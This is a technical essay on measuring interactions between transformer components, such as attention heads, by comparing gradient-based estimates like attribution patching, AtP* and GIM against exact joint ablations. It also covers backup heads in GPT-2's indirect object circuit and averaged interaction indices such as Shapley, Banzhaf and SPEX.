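With both outputs at 1, attribution patching gives the correct effect of 1 for each unit. The warning score is 0, and the mixed derivative and the two-state gradient both estimate the interaction as −1. But the score is 1 with neither unit ablated, 0 with either one ablated and −2 with both ablated, so the interaction is actually +1. The second term has no effect until both units are at least partly ablated, so testing one unit at a time can't detect it.

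Erramilli comes closer to testing pairs, using an artificial system of 64 components with a few planted effects, so the correct answer is known. In that system, Hessian-vector products recovered pair interactions that first-order estimates missed. Erramilli also states that using these products to predict full-sized interventions requires the response to be quadratic along the path. Otherwise, the products describe only the curvature near the starting point, and a prediction needs either an average along the path or some measurements at full size.

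No one seems to have systematically compared mixed derivatives with measured joint ablations in a trained language model yet. Both are quick to compute for the heads of GPT-2 small.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Failures like the toy ones also occur in real transformers. Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important units, and addressed both in a modified method called AtP*.

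Gradient estimates can fail when attention is saturated. A head scores each token by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from that token, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If only one key changes, the weight on its token is a sigmoid function of that token's score. Suppose a token scores 6 above the only other token, which gives it a weight of 0.998, and replacing its key lowers its score to 2 below the other token's. The weight falls by 0.88, to 0.119. The initial slope is only 0.0025, so a linear estimate for the same change of 8 in the score predicts a drop of 0.02.

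AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly with the replacement query or key, and uses a gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, this fix removed many of the cases where attribution patching ranked an important query or key far too low. But it applies only when the query or key is itself the unit being replaced. When the unit is an earlier head's output, the gradient still passes through the saturated softmax of any later head that the output influences.

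The second reason is that a unit's direct effect can cancel with its indirect effect through later units. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by only 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Some estimates therefore avoid the cancellation. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so these averages are unsuitable for computing an interaction as a difference between two effects.

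Cancellation also makes that difference sensitive to small errors in the two effects. With L5H5 ablated, the effect of L8H6 in the indirect object task falls from 1.21 to 0.71. If the two-state gradient underestimates one of these effects by 10% and overestimates the other by 10%, the estimated interaction is off by 0.19, more than a third of its true size. For pairs with weaker interactions, such errors would make even the sign of the estimate unreliable.

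### An OR gate inside the softmax

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe an interaction between the attention scores of a single head, which they call attention self-repair. In their example, the head gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each and a third token a weight of 0. The first two tokens have a value of 1 and the third has a value of 0, so the head's output is 1. Ablating the score of either of the first two tokens shifts all the attention to the other, and the output stays at 1. Ablating both scores shifts the attention to the third token and the output drops to 0, so the interaction is an OR gate with I = +1.

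They prove that the gradient vanishes in such cases. If sⱼ is the attention weight on token j and gⱼ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, then the derivative with respect to the token's score is

sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

where the sum runs over the other tokens. Tokens with similar values have similar derivatives, so their terms cancel. Tokens with different values contribute little if their weights are close to zero.

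The mixed derivative has the same problem. In the example it equals −2s₁s₂s₃, where s₃ is the weight on the third token, so it approaches zero as s₃ does. The head is in a flat region, like that of Y = min(1, a + b) where a + b > 1.

Edin and colleagues address this with a method called GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), which changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly. Tokens with different values then get enough weight to keep the gradient from vanishing.
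- It holds the scale of the normalisation layers fixed, which removes their contribution to self-repair.
- It halves the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. The ordinary gradient counts the input's influence once through each factor and predicts a drop of 360 when the input goes to zero.

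GIM is meant to estimate what happens when several interacting parts change together. In Llama-3.2-1B, Edin and colleagues ablated the two largest attention scores in cases they had identified as self-repair. The joint effect consistently exceeded the sum of the single effects, and GIM's softmax modification predicted it better than ordinary gradients did. This comparison between gradients and joint ablation in a language model is limited to attention scores within one head, chosen because the tokens contribute alike, and it tests first-order gradients instead of mixed derivatives. GIM also gives one number per unit or connection, which isn't enough to recover the interaction of a particular pair.

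This aim probably explains GIM's mixed results. On a benchmark that scores circuits on how well they preserve the model's performance, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching of connections and 1.56 for the best version with integrated gradients. But when Zhang and Wang compared GIM's estimates with the effects of ablating single heads, they were less accurate than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 on the indirect object task, GIM's error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching. An estimate that includes damage from losing several parts will be too high for a head whose loss the others can compensate for.

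GIM can still be more accurate on single units. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, Zhang and Wang report a head error of 2.6% for GIM, 2.9% for AtP* and 4.4% for attribution patching. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right target depends on the question, and that GIM assumes a change will affect all the interacting attention scores.

### Checking an estimate

A gradient estimate should be compared with an ablation only when both refer to the same intervention. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* compared zero ablation with restoring outputs in a corrupted run, using the same units in five circuits. The two effect sizes differed by 0.224 to 0.852. No improvement to the gradient would close such a gap, because the two operations measure the effects of different changes to the network.

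Step halving tests whether the curvature is roughly constant along A's path. For the two-state gradient, this means setting A's gate to ½ instead of 1, computing the change in B's estimated effect, and doubling it. If the curvature is constant, the result matches the original estimate. One extra forward and backward pass per unit covers every pair that includes that unit. In the networks below, both outputs are again 1 and ablation sets them to 0.

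| Network | Exact I | Mixed derivative | Two-state gradient | Half step, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| sigmoid(4(a + b) − 5) | −0.42 | +0.65 | +0.61 | +1.21 |
| max(0, a + b − 0.9) | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| min(0.9, a + b) | +0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ab − 2(1 − a)²(1 − b)² | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The check detects the problem with the sigmoid, where halving the step doubles the estimate. It misses the problems in the last three networks, because nothing unusual happens while B is intact. A disagreement is therefore good evidence of a problem, but finding none is only weak evidence that the estimate is right.

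The remaining cases can be detected only by exact joint ablations, which are worth running on a sample of pairs. The sample should include pairs with large estimates, to find false alarms, and randomly chosen pairs with estimates near zero, to find missed interactions. Kramár and colleagues do a similar check for single units by patching random subsets of those that attribution patching ranked low. For Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000 joint ablations would take about three minutes at the speed quoted earlier for single heads.

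Random sampling can miss strong interactions when they are rare. If 300 random pairs from the bottom of the ranking contain no strong interaction, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the low-ranked pairs have one. But 1% of the pairs in Llama-3.1-8B is still more than 5,000.

The exact measurements can also correct the other estimates. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, Erramilli found that attribution patching overestimated the effects of large interventions by a fairly constant factor. Its predictions explained 82% of the variance in the effects of new interventions, and multiplying them by one fitted number raised this to 96%. Fitting that number to only eight measurements was enough to reach about 95%.

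*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* finds that a few units account for most of the error and that each unit's error is consistent across prompts of the same task, so it fits a separate correction for each unit. Neither study tested this on pairs. A single positive multiplier can't fix a wrong sign, so the correction needs to be tested on pairs that were not used to fit it.

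The last check is how often the estimated and exact interactions have the same sign. It should exclude pairs whose exact interaction is within its sampling error of zero, because their signs are mostly noise. All 36 pairs of S-inhibition heads and the heads that supply them have negative interactions, so an estimate that always returned a negative number would score 100% on them. In a sample with both signs, the estimate should at least match the exact sign more often than always guessing the more common one would. If it doesn't, the gradients should be used only to choose which pairs to ablate, and the sign should come from the four runs.

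## From pairs to larger sets of units

Pairwise interactions can fail to predict the effect of ablating three or more units together, even when the interaction of every pair is known exactly. Ablations of that size are common. Pruning can remove hundreds of units at once, and researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it.

### Single, pair and triple terms

Take three units A, B and C, and write E(AB) for the joint effect of A and B. Testing every combination takes eight runs. The triple interaction is what remains of the joint effect of all three after subtracting the single effects and the pair interactions:

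I(A,B,C) = E(ABC) − [E(A) + E(B) + E(C)] − [I(A,B) + I(A,C) + I(B,C)]

Each pair interaction subtracts two single effects, as in I(A,B) = E(AB) − E(A) − E(B), and each unit belongs to two pairs. Substituting the definitions therefore gives

I(A,B,C) = E(ABC) − E(AB) − E(AC) − E(BC) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)

Moving the two brackets of the first formula to the other side turns it into an exact expansion with seven terms:

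E(ABC) = E(A) + E(B) + E(C) + I(A,B) + I(A,C) + I(B,C) + I(A,B,C)

The interaction term for a larger set is likewise its joint effect minus the terms of all its smaller subsets, a calculation called Möbius inversion. The joint effect is therefore the sum of the set's own term and those of its smaller subsets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this expansion for activation patching. The number of runs doubles with every added unit, from eight for three units to about 67 million for the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit.

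The triple interaction also equals the change in I(A,B) when C is ablated. So if no pair's interaction depends on whether other units are ablated, single effects and pair interactions predict every larger ablation exactly. In gate notation, the triple interaction is minus the average of the third mixed derivative over a cube. The Hessian contains only second derivatives, so it has no entry for this term.

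In the three toy networks below, the intact score is 1 and ablating all three units takes it to 0.

| Network | Each single effect | Each pair interaction | Triple interaction | Joint effect predicted from singles and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one unit suffices | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Any two units suffice | 0 | +1 | −2 | 3 |
| All three needed | 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The true joint effect is 1 in every row, so every prediction is wrong. The first network is the worst case for a search, because every measurement of one or two units is zero. With gates s, t and u, its score is 1 − stu, so the mixed second derivatives in the intact network are also zero. The triple interaction is +1 both when any one unit suffices and when all three are needed, so its sign alone is not enough to tell redundancy from joint need.

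In GPT-2 small, the backup head L11H2 has an interaction of 0.596 with the three name movers as a group, but 0.008 with L9H9, one of the three, alone. The rest of the group interaction must come from L11H2's pairs with the other two name movers and from higher-order terms.

### Many small terms

Weak individual interactions don't guarantee that the higher-order terms are negligible. Suppose 100 units each output 0.01 and the score is the cube of their sum, so the intact score is 1. Zero-ablating all of them has an effect of 1, which divides as follows:

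| Terms | Number | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 100 | 0.029701 | 2.970 |
| Pair interactions | 4,950 | −0.000594 | −2.940 |
| Triple interactions | 161,700 | 0.000006 | 0.970 |

A pair interaction is only 2% of a single effect, and a triple interaction is 1% of a pair interaction. Yet the single effects and pair interactions together predict a joint effect of 0.03, when the true effect is 1. If we ablate only ten of the units, they predict 0.2703, and the true effect is 0.2710. Single effects and pair interactions suffice when ablating the whole set, not just each unit, moves the later layers' input only a short way, so that the curvature stays about the same.

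MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris suggest a test for interactions within a group that takes little compute: compare the group's joint effect with the sum of its single effects. If the two differ, some of the units interact, but the test doesn't show which ones. If they agree, either the units don't interact or their interactions cancel out.

Gong and colleagues report both numbers for the name movers and their backups, using zero ablation on prompts with a mean logit difference of 2.57.

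| Ablated heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group is nearly additive, so testing only within the groups would have revealed little interaction. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is more than the sum of all eleven single effects. Subtracting the single effects and the 55 pair interactions from the joint effect would show how much of it comes from higher-order interactions.

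### Ablating a whole circuit

The expansion also works with groups of units in place of single units. Four runs then give the interaction between two groups, which is the sum of the terms for every set containing at least one unit from each group.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided the heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 in the indirect object circuit and the 118 outside it. They ablated heads by replacing their outputs with outputs from prompts with three unrelated names. On average, ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, ablating the other heads lowered it by 1.44, and ablating all 144 lowered it by 3.68. The interaction between the two groups is therefore about −2.52. Ablating all the heads lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

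When every head's output is replaced, no information about "Mary" or "John" reaches the last token. The logit difference should then be close to zero on average, which implies a logit difference of about 3.7 for the intact model. Ablating the circuit alone would reduce the logit difference to about −1.1, so the remaining heads raise the logit for "John" relative to "Mary". Ablating those heads as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

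The outside heads thus help the model when the circuit is intact and harm it when the circuit is ablated. The usual test of a circuit's faithfulness ablates everything outside it, so it measures only the loss of 1.44. That loss is not a fixed contribution of the 118 heads, because it depends on the circuit being intact.

### How a head's effect grows after a group is removed

Conditional co-ablation, the method by Gong and colleagues for finding backups, uses the same grouping but tests one candidate at a time. Suppose the removed group contains A and B, and the candidate is U. Subtracting the expansion of E(AB) from that of E(ABU) leaves only the terms that contain U. The growth in U's effect is therefore

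E(U given A and B) − E(U) = I(A,U) + I(B,U) + I(A,B,U)

With three name movers in the group, the growth is the sum of three pair terms, three triple terms and one term for all four heads. The method obtains this sum without measuring the terms separately. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it takes 283 runs per prompt besides the intact one, while measuring the pair interactions alone would take 567.

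The ranking score is one step removed from this sum. Gong and colleagues record the change in all the logits as a vector v and measure its size as vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher matrix of the intact output. A candidate's score is the size of its effect after the group is removed minus its size before. If δ is the original effect and Δ the summed interactions, the score is

2δᵀFΔ + ΔᵀFΔ

For a perfectly dormant backup, δ is zero and only the second term remains. A head whose effect changes from −1 to +1 has an interaction of 2 but a score of zero, because the size of its effect is unchanged. The score is good for finding heads that become more influential, but it may miss heads whose effect mainly changes sign.

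The case for conditioning rests partly on a proof by Gong and colleagues that single-unit measurements of the intact network can't distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. Mixed derivatives, which the proof does not cover, do distinguish them when the backup replaces a single unit, as in Y = a + b − ab. But if two primary units and a backup can each produce the full score alone, the backup's mixed derivatives are also zero, and its effect appears only when both primary units are ablated.

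### How well the ranking finds backups

Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers on 96 prompts and ranked the other heads, counting the eight documented backups as correct. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Measurement | Intact network | Name movers removed | Change between the two |
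|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect on all logits | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP* with repeated backward passes | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Comparing the two states matters far more here than choosing between ablations and gradients. The gradient version reaches 0.938, although it uses the logit difference and needs backward passes. This is encouraging for selecting heads with the two-state gradient, but a good ranking doesn't show that the estimated interactions have the right size.

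Pairs are also nearly enough for this purpose. Ranking heads by growth computed from their pair interactions with the name movers gives 0.927, so the higher-order terms add little to the ranking. Removing only the name mover with the largest ablation effect gives 0.94.

The top of the list is less accurate than these scores suggest, with only four of the eight backups among the first eight heads and about six among the first twenty. Other simple signals also separate the backups. Attention from the last token to "Mary" gives 0.96 with no ablation, though choosing this signal requires knowing what the heads do. The correlation between each head's output size and the name movers' output sizes gives 0.93. So 0.665 is the best of the tested per-head attribution scores, but other signals from the intact network can separate the backups better.

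The ranking also depends on which heads are removed, which is stronger evidence. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, change in the output and depth. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave a mean score of 0.40 on new prompts, slightly worse than chance. Removing four unrelated heads along with the name movers lowered the score to 0.74.

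They also reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter and measured the documented backups' ablation effects at each step. The average effect rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These nearly equal increases suggest that the mixed derivative, averaged over the backups' gates, changes little along the name movers' path. On average, a small step would have predicted most of the full change, but individual heads or prompts could behave differently.

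The evidence beyond the documented backups is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with a direct measure of repair for four groups of heads on three prompt forms each. They removed the group, then held one other head's output at its value in the intact model and measured the further loss. The rank correlation with the score was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only +0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201). One reason may be that holding a head's output fixed removes only the repair due to changes in that output. The head's ablation effect can also grow because later layers become more sensitive to an unchanged output.

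A further test used eight other models and a task of repeating a token sequence. In each model, the experimenters removed four induction heads together with ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. This did, on average, 6.70 times as much damage as removing the same four with ten random heads. The ratio was 6.86 when AtP* chose the ten heads in the intact network, so conditioning had no clear advantage in this test.

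### Averages over contexts

Conditional co-ablation requires a group to start from. Without one, we can average a pair's interaction over many contexts, where a context is the set of other units ablated at the same time. With three units there are only two contexts for A and B:

| Network | I(A,B), C intact | I(A,B), C ablated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one unit suffices | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
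| Any two units suffice | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| All three needed | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

When any one unit is enough on its own, the average detects redundancy that a pairwise test in the intact network misses. But the average is zero when any two units are enough, because A and B interact strongly in both contexts but with opposite signs, so the two interactions cancel.

The Shapley interaction index is the best-known average of this kind. For n units, a context with k ablated units gets the weight

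k! (n − k − 2)! / (n − 1)!

This is the same as choosing k at random from 0 to n − 2 and then choosing a random set of that size. Published versions usually have the opposite sign to I.

A mixed derivative gives the same average. Let the experimenter ablate each unit independently, with probability p_A for A, p_B for B and so on, and let M be the expected score. M is a straight line in each probability, and differentiating it once in p_A and once in p_B gives

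−∂²M/∂p_A∂p_B = average of I(A,B) over the random contexts

When all other probabilities are zero, this is the ordinary I(A,B). When they are all one half, every context has equal weight, which gives the Banzhaf interaction index. We get the Shapley index by giving the other units a common probability p and averaging the result uniformly over p from 0 to 1, because the integral of pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²⁻ᵏ over that range equals the weight above.

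This derivative describes full ablations, so it doesn't require smooth activation functions and also works for accuracy. The usual backward pass doesn't compute it, because it differentiates within a single run, while M averages over many runs. One batch of randomly ablated runs can be used to estimate the derivative for every pair. When the ablation probability is one half, each centred score is multiplied by +1 if A and B are both intact or both ablated and by −1 otherwise, and the estimate is −4 times the mean of these products. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, 10,000 runs give a standard error of about 0.04 for each pair.

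The choice of probability changes what the average measures. Ablating half of a model's heads may leave it unable to do the task, so the average can reflect damaged networks more than the intact one. Lower probabilities keep the contexts closer to normal operation, but then A and B are rarely ablated together unless the experimenter deliberately samples those cases.

An average can also run over prompts. MacLeod and colleagues consider a score that depends on two parts, and compare its mean in two situations:

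K = (mean score with both parts from the same prompt) − (mean score with the parts from independent prompts)

K is minus the average interaction when each ablated part gets its output from its own randomly drawn prompt. Ablating either part or both combines outputs from unrelated prompts, so the three ablated runs have the same mean score. If the score is the product of the two outputs, K is their covariance. Two units whose outputs are multiplied can therefore have an average interaction of zero because those outputs are uncorrelated across prompts.

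### Separate numbers for redundancy and synergy

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a single signed number per pair is the wrong way to summarize interactions. In their main example, the output is 1 if an odd number of three binary inputs are 1. They replace missing inputs with random bits. The output then averages one half unless all three inputs are known, so restoring one or two doesn't change the average, and the entire effect is a three-way interaction.

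Interaction indices that keep each order separate give zero for every pair in this example. The Shapley interaction index gives +1/4 or −1/4, depending on whether the output is 1 or 0. Aghilar and colleagues instead measure how much restoring an input reduces the squared error in every context, and report three numbers:

- Uniqueness is the smallest reduction in any context.
- Redundancy is the reduction when the input is restored alone, minus the smallest one.
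- Synergy is the largest reduction minus the reduction when the input is restored alone.

Each input gets 0, 0 and 1/2, so the method identifies pure synergy. The comparison is a little unfair to the Shapley index because the two methods use different scores. If we apply the index to the squared error, it has the same sign for every pair and input, which also indicates synergy. The network in which any two units suffice is a better example of why separate numbers are useful, since the average there hides two real and opposite interactions.

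For pairs, redundancy becomes the largest positive I(A,B) in any context, and synergy becomes the absolute value of the most negative I(A,B). Both are 1 when any two of three units suffice. Aghilar and colleagues computed these values for ten heads of the indirect object circuit by running all 1,024 combinations with mean ablation. The table gives averages over the pairs in each row.

| Pair of roles | Pairs | Redundancy | Synergy |
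|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.165 | 0.272 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.039 | 0.200 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.003 | 0.383 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.226 | 0.000 |

The redundancy between the duplicate-token head and the induction head makes sense, because both signal that a name repeats. The synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads is consistent with their negative pairwise interactions, and may likewise come from one head passing a signal to the other. The name movers have substantial redundancy and synergy, which would partly cancel in a single average. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs with the same role as mainly redundant in one caption, but their averages show more synergy than redundancy.

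With ten heads, each pair has 256 contexts, and the most extreme values among them tend to include the largest errors. If a pair never interacted but each measurement of the interaction had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, its redundancy and synergy would both come out at about 0.14. An extreme value may also come from a network so heavily damaged that it operates very differently from the intact one. Reporting the context along with the value would let readers judge whether this is the case.

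### Searching for a few important interactions

Running every combination is feasible for ten heads but not for a whole model. *SPEX*, by Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), relies on the assumption that only a few interactions matter. It was designed for input features such as words and handles around a thousand of them.

The method writes the score, as a function of which features are present, as a Fourier expansion. Each term belongs to one set of features and changes sign whenever a feature in the set is added or removed. The random-ablation formula above computes the terms for pairs. There are too many terms to estimate separately, since 1,000 features have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. SPEX chooses its masks so that each calculation mixes many terms in a known pattern. If few terms are large, a decoding algorithm of the kind used to correct errors in transmitted messages can identify their sets.

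This still takes tens of thousands of model runs. *ProxySPEX*, by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), reduces the number about tenfold by also assuming that large interactions usually come with sizeable terms for some of their subsets. It masks features at random, trains gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the model's output from the masks, and extracts the interactions from the trees. The experiments apply this to attention heads in a language model answering questions, as well as to inputs.

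Whether an interaction has such smaller terms depends on the expansion. When any one of three units is enough to preserve the score, the Möbius expansion around the intact network has only a triple term. The Fourier expansion of the same network also has a term of size 1/8 for every single unit and every pair, because random masks often remove one or two of the units, and the score then depends on those that remain. Decision trees can build on these smaller terms. They would have more trouble if the score depended on whether an odd number of the three units were intact, because no single unit or pair would then help to predict it.

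A sparse search can therefore find interactions that a pairwise scan of the intact network misses, but finding none is evidence that there are none only if the search's assumptions hold. Testing the fitted expansion on new masks shows how well it predicts similar random ablations, but not how well it predicts a particular large ablation, such as removing a whole circuit, which still has to be run separately.
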